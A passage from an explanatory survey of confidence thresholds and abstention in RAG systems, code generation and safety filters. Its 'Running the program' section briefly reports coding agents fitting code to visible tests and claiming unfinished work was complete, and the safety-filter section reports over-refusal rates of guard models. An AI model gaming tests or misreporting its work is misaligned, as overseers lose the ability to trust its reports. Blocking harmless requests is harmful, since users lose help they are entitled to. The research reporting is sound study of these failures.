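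A misleading passage can be highly relevant, so scoring passages for relevance doesn't solve the problem of confidently wrong answers. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested this with retrieval that favoured misleading evidence. Withholding more answers barely improved accuracy when a standard relevance score determined which ones to withhold. With a model trained to judge whether the evidence was safe to rely on, withholding the lowest-scoring 20% raised accuracy from 52.6% to 62.0%, and withholding half raised it to 78.0%.

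### Sufficient and insufficient passages

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a more useful distinction, between sufficient and insufficient context. Retrieved context is sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible, definite answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A live system can use this label because applying it doesn't require knowing the right answer. However, sufficient passages can still be false.

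Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts by hand, according to whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition of sufficient context and one example, matched 93% of these labels. The researchers then used the model to label 452 questions from FreshQA, which covers changing facts, and 500 each from Musique and HotPotQA, which often require combining several facts. The context was sufficient for 77% of FreshQA questions but only about 45% of Musique questions.

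The table shows how four models from 2024 did on the 115 hand-labelled pairs, with selective error calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Context | Right | Withheld | Wrong | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 13% |
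| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Sufficient | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Insufficient | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 78% |

All four models abstained much more often when the context was insufficient, but three of them were wrong in most of the answers they still gave. The insufficient rows cover only 52 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The models also made errors in the sufficient rows, so better retrieval alone would not prevent every wrong answer.

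Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without retrieval to 52% with it, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that any context at all may increase a model's confidence.

Thakur and colleagues appear to find the opposite. They tested 27 models in 40 configurations, since some models can run with or without extended reasoning. Their 300 unanswerable questions were about items added to Minecraft after the index was frozen. Retrieving five passages significantly increased how often models admitted they lacked the answer in 38 of the 40 configurations.

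Joren and colleagues' count of abstentions included questions that the documents had made answerable, where less abstention is an improvement. Thakur and colleagues counted abstentions only on questions that called for them, so their result is better evidence about whether retrieval helps a model recognise when information is missing, at least in a single domain.

More elaborate retrieval undid part of the benefit. When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of passages, correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations, to an average of 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Rewriting the query and reordering the results reduced correct abstention in all 12 models tested. Models newer than those of 2024 were not reliably better at abstaining.

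### Combining sufficiency with confidence

A system that withheld every answer based on insufficient context would lose many right ones. On the three larger sets of questions in the study by Joren and colleagues, the best models were right 35% to 62% of the time even when the context was insufficient. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, or the passages supplied the one fact missing from its training. In other cases it guessed correctly between two options, or the automatic label was wrong.

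Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and used P(True). For proprietary models, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. A smaller model, FLAMe, supplied the sufficiency label, with 88% accuracy on the hand-labelled pairs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each signal a weight and adds them:

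score = a × confidence + b × sufficiency + constant

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and the system answers if the score reaches a threshold t. Solving for confidence gives:

confidence ≥ (t − constant − b × sufficiency) / a

The rule is therefore equivalent to two confidence thresholds, with the one for sufficient context lower by b/a. If b/a were 0.25, the system might require a confidence of 0.65 to answer when the context was sufficient and 0.90 when it was not.

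Combining confidence with context sufficiency raised Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on HotPotQA by more than 10 percentage points at the strictest settings, compared with using confidence alone at the same coverage. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5 points on the same questions at about 70% coverage. On Musique, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, sufficiency had a weight of zero in the regression, so the thresholds for sufficient and insufficient context were the same. Separate thresholds can help, but the benefit depends on the model and the questions.

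### Instructions that reverse the error

The models tested by Joren and colleagues answered too often when the passages were insufficient. A different prompt can make a model abstain too often. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B with instructions to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". With ordinary retrieved passages, the model answered correctly in 77.6% of runs and abstained in 12.2%. With three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs.

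No threshold can improve coverage in the second case, because the model gives no answers for the software to accept. Declining to answer is right if the operator wants only answers with a source, but if the assistant may also use what the model already knows, it misses every question the model could have answered without the documents. A threshold chosen to screen out wrong answers under a permissive prompt could only withhold more of the few answers that remain under this prompt.

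Fasolino's experiment covered one small model and 37 distinct questions, and its irrelevant passages were easier to recognise than the partly relevant ones that Joren and colleagues used. The prompt may therefore explain only part of the difference. However, Thakur and colleagues' results provide some support for the prompt's effect, since a prompt that restricted models to the context made them decline many answerable questions.

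In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) shows that an instruction can replace one error with another. Llama 3.1 8B answered real user questions, half of which rested on a false assumption. With an ordinary prompt, it never challenged the false assumptions. When instructed to point them out, it challenged 74% of the questions with a false assumption but also 57% of the sound ones. With the instruction, the model objected more often but was not much better at distinguishing the two kinds of question. When Wagner applied the instruction only to questions flagged by a probe on the model's internal activations, the model challenged 42% of the questions with a false assumption and 14% of the sound ones.

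### Confidence under noisy or conflicting passages

Even when the prompt stays the same, confidence doesn't respond reliably to bad passages. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models one passage with the right answer and two that either supported a wrong answer or were irrelevant. Passages that supported a wrong answer left average stated confidence about the same, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 35.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Irrelevant passages increased confidence. Both kinds of passage also made confidence scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

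Training can make a model's confidence in these answers more reliable. Liu and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 2,000 examples in which the model judged each passage before stating its confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, average ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.266 and AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.751. Calibration was still poor, and the researchers did not test larger or proprietary models.

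Confidence estimates based on agreement between sampled answers were much more accurate when the right passage was present. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, sampled 16 answers to each question and measured how often they agreed. On English questions, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.026 when one of the ten contained the answer. These figures exclude questions the model refused to answer.

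Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions that Zhou and colleagues had classed as ones it could answer. It refused 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages, but none when one of the ten was useful.

In an older medical study, Llama 2 70B was underconfident with good passages and overconfident with bad ones. In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 2,206 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, supplying either an explanation that supported the answer or three irrelevant documents. With the explanation placed before the question, Llama 2 70B was right 73% of the time, but its average confidence was about 50%. With irrelevant documents, it was right 32% of the time, and its average confidence was about 39%. Pooling the two conditions would cancel out part of the measured miscalibration,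 as pooling exam subjects did.

Phi-3.5 was overconfident in both conditions, but much more so with irrelevant documents. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 52%, while its average confidence fell only from about 0.96 to 0.85. A confidence threshold chosen where most searches find relevant documents would therefore let through too many errors where searches don't.

### Separate thresholds for answerability and correctness

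An answer can fail because the question has no supportable answer, or because the model answered a reasonable question wrongly. Wagner calls these matters answerability and correctness, and gives each its own score and threshold. The system answers only if both scores are high enough:

answerability ≥ τ_A and confidence ≥ τ_C

Wagner tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, without retrieved documents, on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Scores based on token probability detected unanswerable questions poorly, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, while probes reached 0.97 to 0.99. Part of the probes' success came from differences in vocabulary, since a classifier that used only the questions' words reached 0.87. On real user questions with false assumptions, the probes reached only 0.69 to 0.73, and token probability reached 0.50 to 0.58.

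Wagner then tried to certify, at 90% confidence, that the thresholds met two limits. The system could answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and give at most 50% of the wrong answers that the model produced for answerable questions. These limits differ from a limit on selective error. The table shows the share of right answers that the system gave on separate test questions and whether both limits passed certification.

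| Model | Confidence threshold only | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12%, certified | 62%, failed |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38%, failed | 75%, failed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27%, certified | 100%, failed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31%, certified | 75%, certified |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41%, failed | 47%, certified |

Using two thresholds let through more right answers for every model, but it passed certification for only two of the five models, while the confidence threshold passed for three. A single score learned from both signals also passed for two models, with coverage of 88% for Gemma and 81% for Llama. The main practical reason to keep two thresholds is that this score can't show separately how well the system controls each type of error.

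Small samples caused some of the failures. With two thresholds, Gemma gave 7 of its 22 wrong answers (32%) during certification and withheld the rest, but the upper confidence bound was 52%. A system that withheld all 18 of 18 wrong answers would still have an upper bound of 15%. No model passed with a limit of 20% or 30% on wrong answers.

The coverage figures are also uncertain. Llama's 75% is 12 of 16 right answers. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data, Llama obtained a certificate in 68 of them, with average coverage of 59%, and Gemma obtained a certificate in only 18 of them.

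In a RAG system, a sufficiency score could serve as the answerability score, although Wagner did not test this. Zhou and colleagues tested a related rule with documents. The rule first estimates whether the model already knows the answer, using the model's uncertainty without documents and the change in uncertainty when documents are added. It applies a refusal threshold only if the model seems not to know. With ten irrelevant passages and no extra training, wrongful refusals fell from 77.0% with a single threshold to 28.2% with the rule. The share of questions that ended in a right answer or a proper refusal rose from 43.7% to 52.3%. The test favoured the rule because every passage was irrelevant, and the rule requires running the model both with and without documents.

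### A confidence filter for customer support

Huang and colleagues describe a filter in production at the bank Capital One. Support agents ask a system questions about internal procedures, and it searches about 8,500 documents for answers. To train the filter, the bank sampled answers that agents had rated up or down, and experts checked whether they were correct and complete. A small network then learned to predict from Llama 3.1 8B's activations whether an answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.772, compared with 0.663 for token probabilities.

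The published precision and withholding rates imply roughly the following results per 1,000 responses.

| Threshold | Precision | Responses shown | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 856 | 51 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 701 | 35 | 234 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 480 | 14 | 434 |

Huang and colleagues highlight a threshold of 0.5, which gives 95% precision and withholds 29.9% of responses. But most of the benefit comes from a threshold of 0.1, which removes about half of the wrong answers. Raising it to 0.5 removes about 16 more but also withholds another 139 right ones. By Chow's rule, that increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least about ten times as bad as an abstention. This may be true at a bank, but Huang and colleagues don't estimate how much worse a wrong answer is.

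An operator also shouldn't read the score as a probability, because about 155 responses scored between 0.1 and 0.5 and roughly 90% of them were right.

Even within this system, supplying only the top document instead of the top seven raised the share of responses withheld from 29.9% to 47.5% and precision from 95% to 97%. The retriever found the right document among its top five results for 80% of questions and among its top ten for 84%, so the top seven probably missed it for 16% to 20%. Huang and colleagues assumed retrieval was correct when they modelled confidence, and they did not measure retrieval errors separately. Precision could therefore be much lower than the overall 95% for questions whose document was missing.

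### Fitting the threshold to the live system

An operator should choose a RAG threshold using answers produced with the live retriever, index and prompt, because changing any of them can alter what a score means. Liu and colleagues replaced BM25, a keyword search, with Contriever, which compares texts by meaning. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC fell from 0.747 to 0.661, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's rose from 0.716 to 0.754. An operator would have had to test each model to know whether its AUROC would rise or fall.

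The layout of the prompt also affects accuracy and calibration. When Ozaki and colleagues moved three irrelevant documents from before the question to after it, Phi-3.5's accuracy fell from 52% to 39%, and its calibration error rose from 34 to 43 percentage points.

Changes to the index alter the mix of sufficient and insufficient contexts. If deleted or outdated documents make insufficient contexts more common, overall error rises even though the threshold and each group's error rate stay the same, as it did when code requests replaced general ones.

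The operator should measure the error rate separately for requests with insufficient context and, if there are enough examples, set a separate threshold for them. Each labelled example must include the passages given to the model, since a later search may return different ones. If there are enough requests with conflicting passages, the operator should count those separately too, because the model's confidence may not fall when passages conflict.

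The live system must assign requests to the sub-slice automatically, and the classifiers used by Joren and colleagues were wrong on 7% to 12% of the hand-labelled pairs. The operator should fit the threshold on groups formed from the classifier's labels, because a threshold fitted on perfect human labels would not account for insufficient contexts that the classifier marks as sufficient.

Sometimes the sub-slice is too weak for any useful threshold. If a share μ of its answers is wrong and the target selective error is α, even a perfect confidence score has to withhold a minimum share of them. The best possible system keeps all the right answers, which make up 1 − μ of the total. They must form at least 1 − α of the answers given, so the system can give at most (1 − μ)/(1 − α) of them. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) states the resulting minimum for cases where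 μ is greater than α:

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

When the context was insufficient, 81% of the answers that Gemini 1.5 Pro gave in the hand-labelled test were wrong. To reach a 10% error target, a system with a perfect confidence score would have to withhold 79% of those answers, compared with 5% when the context was sufficient. Real scores are imperfect, so the system would have to withhold more. Withholding every answer that lacks sufficient context and adding the missing documents may be more useful than searching for a better threshold.

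## Generated code

Software can run a generated program and check the result, which it can't do with most other answers. But tests take time and often nobody has written any, so operators would like to use a confidence score to decide which programs to trust. The scores that take the least compute are among the least informative for code.

### Likely tokens in a wrong program

Token probabilities measure confidence in each token separately, but whether a program works depends on all its tokens together. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) describes two solutions to the same task by the open model CodeLlama. The one that compares every pair of elements in a list passes the tests and the one that compares only adjacent elements fails, yet their average token confidence is similar.

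Suppose a program must check whether any two numbers in the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.2 are less than 0.5 apart. A correct program compares 1.0 with 1.2 and returns yes. A faulty one compares only adjacent numbers, 1.0 with 5.0 and 5.0 with 1.2, and returns no. Every line of the faulty program is ordinary Python, so all its tokens can have high probabilities.

A failing program with a high confidence score is an overconfident failure, the kind that can become a wrong-but-answered case.

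### Twenty-three signals in four small models

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder, all open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote Python programs for three benchmarks, and test suites determined which programs worked. Pass rates ranged from 34% to 78% on HumanEval+, which has 164 short tasks, and MBPP+, which has 378. They were only 6.5% to 23.8% on BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 harder tasks that use many software libraries.

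Seventeen of the signals came from the generation stage, including token probabilities, disagreement among up to ten sampled programs, and another language model's judgement. Six "prefill" signals used only the model's processing of the prompt, before it wrote any code. The researchers measured AUROC on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which gives eight combinations of model and benchmark. The best generation-stage signal in each combination had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. The highest prefill AUROC was 0.70, for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, but most were between 0.52 and 0.62.

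No signal was best everywhere. One signal scored 0.681 for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+ but 0.506 for CodeLlama and 0.503 for OpenCoder on the same tasks, barely better than chance.

Average token confidence was almost the same for passing and failing programs. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, it was 0.962 for programs that passed and 0.956 for those that failed. On BigCodeBench, it was higher for failing programs (0.956) than for passing ones (0.943). Averaging only the least confident tenth of the tokens widened that gap, to 0.730 for failing programs and 0.602 for passing ones.

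The effect of a stricter threshold therefore varied widely by model and benchmark. On MBPP+, accepting only the most confident 10% of CodeLlama's programs raised accuracy from 46% to 66%, and accepting only the most confident quarter of Qwen2.5-Coder's raised it from 66% to 80%. OpenCoder's accuracy did not improve; it was 71% overall and 67% in its most confident quarter. On BigCodeBench, a stricter threshold lowered accuracy for two models, as it had for some groups of photographs. None of the most confident 10% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs worked. None of the 285 programs in CodeLlama's most confident quarter worked either, although 285 chosen at random would have included about 19 that did.

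Updating a model can also make its old threshold unsuitable. Instruction tuning raised OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing MBPP+ programs from 0.87 to 0.92, with no measurable change in AUROC. A threshold of 0.90 chosen for the earlier version would let through many more failures from the tuned version.

### The Brier score and the Brier skill score

Calibration seemed to help much more than it did. Rathnasuriya and Yang measured it with the Brier score. For N programs, where p is the predicted probability of a pass and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the formula is:

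Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

On MBPP+, CodeLlama's average token confidence had a Brier score of 0.459. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that turns raw scores into probabilities, reduced this to 0.248. But 46% of the programs passed, and the raw confidence was about 0.92 whether they passed or not. Predicting 0.92 for every program would give almost the same starting score:

0.46 × (1 − 0.92)² + 0.54 × 0.92² ≈ 0.46

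Predicting the pass rate for every program would give the final score:

0.46 × (1 − 0.46)² + 0.54 × 0.46² ≈ 0.248

Platt scaling had done little more than replace 0.92 with 0.46. The Brier skill score reveals this by comparing the Brier score with that of someone who always quotes the pass rate r:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / [r(1 − r)]

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, always predicting the overall pass rate scores 0, and worse forecasts score below 0. CodeLlama's skill score rose from −0.849 to 0.001. The best calibrated skill score among the four models on MBPP+ was 0.041. On BigCodeBench, Platt scaling cut CodeLlama's Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061, but its skill score was again only 0.001 because almost every program failed.

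These probabilities are honest but of little use for abstention, like those of the estimator that always reports 0.5.

In an earlier short paper, *When to Answer and When to Defer*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) gave extra weight to confident errors when fitting the Platt curve. Their preliminary results on MBPP+ were more promising. CodeLlama's Brier score fell from 0.220 to 0.172 and DeepSeek-Coder's from 0.273 to 0.162, with accuracy above 70% at 80% coverage. CodeLlama can't reach that accuracy at the 46% pass rate in the later study, because even a perfect ranking would give only 46/80, or 57.5%. The weighted curve also preserves the order of the scores, so it can't have changed which programs the system accepted at 80% coverage.

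### The least confident token in a revision

Token probability works better when the model revises existing code. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a few edits decide whether a revision is right, while most tokens are trivial. For example, fixing a security warning may only require changing a cookie's "Secure" setting from false to true. Averaging over the whole output obscures that word's probability, so the researchers tried the lowest token probability instead.

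The study tested 14 open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 777 bugs, 1,041 security flaws and 900 code review comments. For the best model on each task, it raised the abstention threshold and checked whether precision stayed roughly at or above that threshold. The table shows the highest threshold that met this condition. "Progress" counts a revision as correct if it moves the code closer to the reference solution.

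| Task and model | Definition of correct | Share correct overall | Highest threshold, whole-output scores | Highest threshold, least-confident-token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, CodeLlama-70B | Exact match | 40.5% | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Bugs, CodeLlama-70B | Progress | 66.8% | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Security flaws, Llama-3.1-70B | Progress | 31.2% | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Security flaws, Llama-3.1-70B | Passes static checks | 72.9% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
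| Review comments, CodeLlama-70B | Exact match | 51.8% | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Review comments, CodeLlama-70B | Progress | 72.4% | 0.42 | 0.90 |

In the first four rows, the highest whole-output scores are close to the overall share of correct revisions, so the scores add little information beyond that average. The scores in the last column allow much stricter thresholds. Those scores also used "local" Platt scaling, which clusters similar revisions and fits a separate curve to each cluster.

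Separate curves made little difference for bugs, lowering expected calibration error (ECE) by at most 0.07, but they lowered it by up to 0.16 for review comments. Lin and colleagues attribute the larger reduction to the wider variety of requests in code review and to differences between the fitting and test examples. These results somewhat overstate the benefit of separate curves, because the researchers reported the cluster settings that gave the best test results. They estimate that choosing good settings for review comments takes 20% to 40% of the new examples, or 180 to 360 labelled revisions.

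A low token probability doesn't always mean an error. When a review comment allows several good edits, the model splits the probability among them. On that task, whole-output scores were generally better than the lowest token probability at ranking correct revisions above wrong ones.

### Frontier models and coding agents

Larger models that work as agents, reading files and editing a project over many steps, are also overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models of early 2026 the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files of a real project. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, after reviewing the finished code, or after reviewing it with instructions to look for bugs.

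| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted success, ordinary review | AUROC before work | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

With only 100 tasks, the differences between the AUROC values could be due to chance, but all the values are low. Seeing the finished code did not clearly help. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task.

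Looking for bugs sometimes exposed a real fault. In one task, the code had to return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer rated the change a sensible one-line addition with an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer identified a later function that would drop the new field and gave the code a 25% chance, and the code failed. Across all tasks, the bug-finding prompt cut Claude Opus 4.5's ECE from 0.37 to 0.24 and reduced its confidence by 0.16 on failures and 0.08 on successes.

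For GPT-5.2-Codex, the same prompt reduced confidence by 0.12 on failures and 0.11 on successes, so it didn't help distinguish the two. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews brought ECE down to 0.01 but couldn't improve their AUROC of 0.58. CodeLlama reached the same limit.

A model's calibration on general questions is a poor predictor of its calibration on code. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of stated confidence, Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.14, far below its 0.37 on the coding tasks. Its accuracy of 74.5% and Brier score of 0.149 imply a skill score of about 0.22, compared with about 0.44 for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. A threshold fitted to general questions would be far too low for code from the same model.

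*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) finds that overconfidence on BigCodeBench tasks fell steadily across the Claude models it tested, and that several frontier models became less overconfident after seeing their own past successes and failures.

### Running the program

Testing a program gives direct evidence of how it behaves, so a failed test can justify rejecting the program whatever its confidence score. Passing is weaker evidence because the tests cover only some inputs and requirements.

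Running code without testing the outcome catches even fewer mistakes. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to carry out business tasks. A wrong field name raised an error that the agent could fix, but a wrong business decision usually did not. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right.

Agents can also fit their code to the tests they see. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other agents that would work on unseen cases. The coding agents often fitted their work to the visible cases instead, and some claimed to have finished work that was incomplete according to their own records. Operators therefore need some tests that the coding agent can't see.

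### Code that passes its tests and is still unsafe

Ordinary tests check what a program does for a normal user and can miss what an attacker could make it do. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested both. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote 36,000 Python programs for 100 tasks designed to provoke security flaws. A program counted as secure only if it passed the ordinary tests and resisted the attacks.

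GPT-4o-mini wrote programs that passed the ordinary tests 35.6% of the time, but only 14.0% of its programs were also secure, so attacks succeeded against about 61% of those that passed. That rate was 69% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 56% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Attacks should succeed less often against everyday code, since these tasks make mistakes more likely.

Siddiq and colleagues also asked each model how likely its code was to be secure. They define False Trust as the share of all programs that were insecure but had a security confidence of at least 0.8. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 33.9%. If an operator used 0.8 as the threshold, the selective error would be much higher, because it counts only the accepted programs. At most 14.0% of all programs could be both secure and accepted, so at least 33.9/(33.9 + 14.0), or 71%, of the accepted programs would be insecure. Elsewhere they report False Trust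 as 16.9%, which would still mean a selective error of at least 55%.

On 125 security repairs in real projects, GPT-4o-mini's False Trust reached 83.2%. Many of the repairs stopped the project from compiling. These build failures explained 82% of the rise in ECE for GPT-4o-mini, 58% for Gemini and 45% for Qwen, and this part of the rise is easy to prevent. Among repairs that did compile, ECE was still about 0.5 for all three models.

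The models judged security somewhat better than ordinary correctness. GPT-4o-mini's ECE was about 0.41 for security and 0.57 for passing the tests. Siddiq and colleagues point out that dangerous commands are visible in the code, while a missing library or setting shows up only when the code runs. The comparison is not quite fair, because they told the models to assume that the code passed its tests when judging security, but counted every program that failed them as insecure.

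Running the ordinary tests first removes that mismatch. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's security ECE from 0.464 to 0.294 by rejecting the 64% of programs that didn't work. The remaining error was too large to justify approving code based on the score alone.

Sending low-scoring programs back to the model for repair made at most 2.4% of them secure, and GPT-4o-mini's repairs broke 69% of the programs that had worked. A person or a separate tool should review low-scoring programs instead.

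### Static analysis

Static analysis checks code for known faults without running it, such as unsafe commands or data that flows from a user into a database query. It needs no test cases and can find flaws on paths that tests never reach. But it covers only the faults its rules describe. It also can't show whether a program does what the user wanted, so deleting a useful function may remove a warning as effectively as repairing the function.

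In the study by Lin and colleagues, the measured success rate depended heavily on the check used. Llama-3.1-70B's security repairs passed the static checks 72.9% of the time, but only 31.2% moved the code closer to the reference repair and 9.7% matched it exactly. Some repairs that differ from the reference may still be valid, so the true success rate is uncertain. A threshold fitted with static checks as the definition of "correct" guarantees only that the accepted code will pass those checks.

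### Agreement between programs

When nobody has written tests, a system can generate several programs and compare their behaviour. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeRefuser, a tool that does this. The model writes 64 programs and 64 tests for a task. The tool runs every program on every test and groups the programs whose outputs match on all of them. If the largest group contains too small a share of the programs, the system refuses the task.

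The aim is to refuse tasks on which three attempts would probably all fail. If c of n sampled programs are correct, the estimated chance that three random ones are all wrong is:

C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3)

Here C(a, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from a set of size a. With 4 correct programs out of 10, the chance is 20/120, or 17%. With 3 correct, it is 35/120, or 29%. At the study's limit of 20%, the system should accept the first task and refuse the second. On a task near the limit, more than half of the programs can be wrong, so accepting the task doesn't mean that a given program is safe to use.

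Tests written by a model can create false disagreement. Suppose the task is to calculate the nth Fibonacci number, and one test uses a negative n. Three correct programs might return 0, report an error or never stop, because the task doesn't define the result. CodeRefuser therefore discards tests that make many programs fail or produce widely different outputs.

The table shows the precision of refusals on HumanEval, meaning the share of refused tasks that the system was right to refuse. Perplexity is a score based on token probability. The last column uses thresholds fitted on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks.

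| Model | Perplexity | Agreement, all tests | Agreement, filtered tests | Filtered tests, thresholds from MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 36% | 61% | 72% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22% | 44% | 73% | 41% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 72% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 41% | 48% | 61% | 72% |

Using agreement also let the model answer more tasks. To stay within the risk limit on MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder had to refuse more than 80% of tasks with perplexity but only 30% with agreement.

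Zhou and colleagues conclude that the thresholds transfer well from one benchmark to the other. The table supports this for three models, but Qwen2.5-Coder's precision fell from 73% to 41%. The size of the fall is uncertain because only about 66 HumanEval tasks were available for testing. Still, the same model may need different thresholds even for two sets of short Python tasks.

Agreement fails when the programs share a mistake. If all 64 compare only adjacent elements, they form one large group and get the highest possible score. When Rathnasuriya and Yang sampled 50 programs per task on MBPP+, CodeLlama never solved about 90 of the 378 tasks, and the best models never solved 45 to 50. Any programs that agreed on those tasks were wrong. Using different models may not be enough either. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks before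 starting work, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The method also requires many generations per task and programs that always give the same output for the same input. An operator can reduce the computation by first building the code and running the available tests and static analysis, then measuring agreement only among the programs that pass. The operator has to set the threshold using programs filtered by the same checks, because removing the obvious failures changes how often programs with a given level of agreement are wrong.

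## Safety filters

When a system withholds a right answer or a working program, the user always loses something. A safety filter is different because some requests should get no answer. The filter can be a guard model that checks requests and replies, or the main model can refuse by itself. Either can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. Researchers call the second error over-refusal. Many systems can escalate an uncertain request to a person or a stronger model.

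### Correct refusals and over-refusal

Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 95 of those and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Its coverage of 86% makes the loss to users look larger than it is, because 95 of the 140 refusals were correct. The miss rate (5 of 100 harmful requests) and the wrong-block rate (45 of 900 harmless ones) describe the filter better, and only the wrong blocks count as lost coverage.

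*RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on biology prompts and separates correct refusals from incorrect ones. Its main comparison uses 141 prompts, and a separate set contains 15 that any well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Ranking models by raw refusal rate would penalise them for those correct refusals.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a filter's errors are harmless items flagged or harmful items missed. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. For example, Llama flagged a sentence about coming out to one's parents, and OLMo missed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

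Older tests of over-refusal have become too easy for the newest models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six current models on 5,914 harmless prompts from public tests and found the classic tests close to saturated, so an operator will learn more from harmless requests in its own traffic.

### When to block

Guard models usually report the probability of harm, so the system blocks requests that score at or above the threshold and allows the rest. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, B the cost of a wrong block and M the cost of a miss. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, and allowing has an expected cost of pM. The system should block when (1 − p)B ≤ pM, which rearranges to:

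p ≥ B / (B + M)

If missing a harmful request is 49 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is a 1/50 chance of harm, so the system should answer only if it is more than 98% sure that the request is harmless. For example, suppose 100 requests each have a 3% chance of being harmful. Blocking them all would wrongly block about 97 harmless requests. Allowing them all would miss about 3 harmful ones, which is as bad as 147 wrong blocks.

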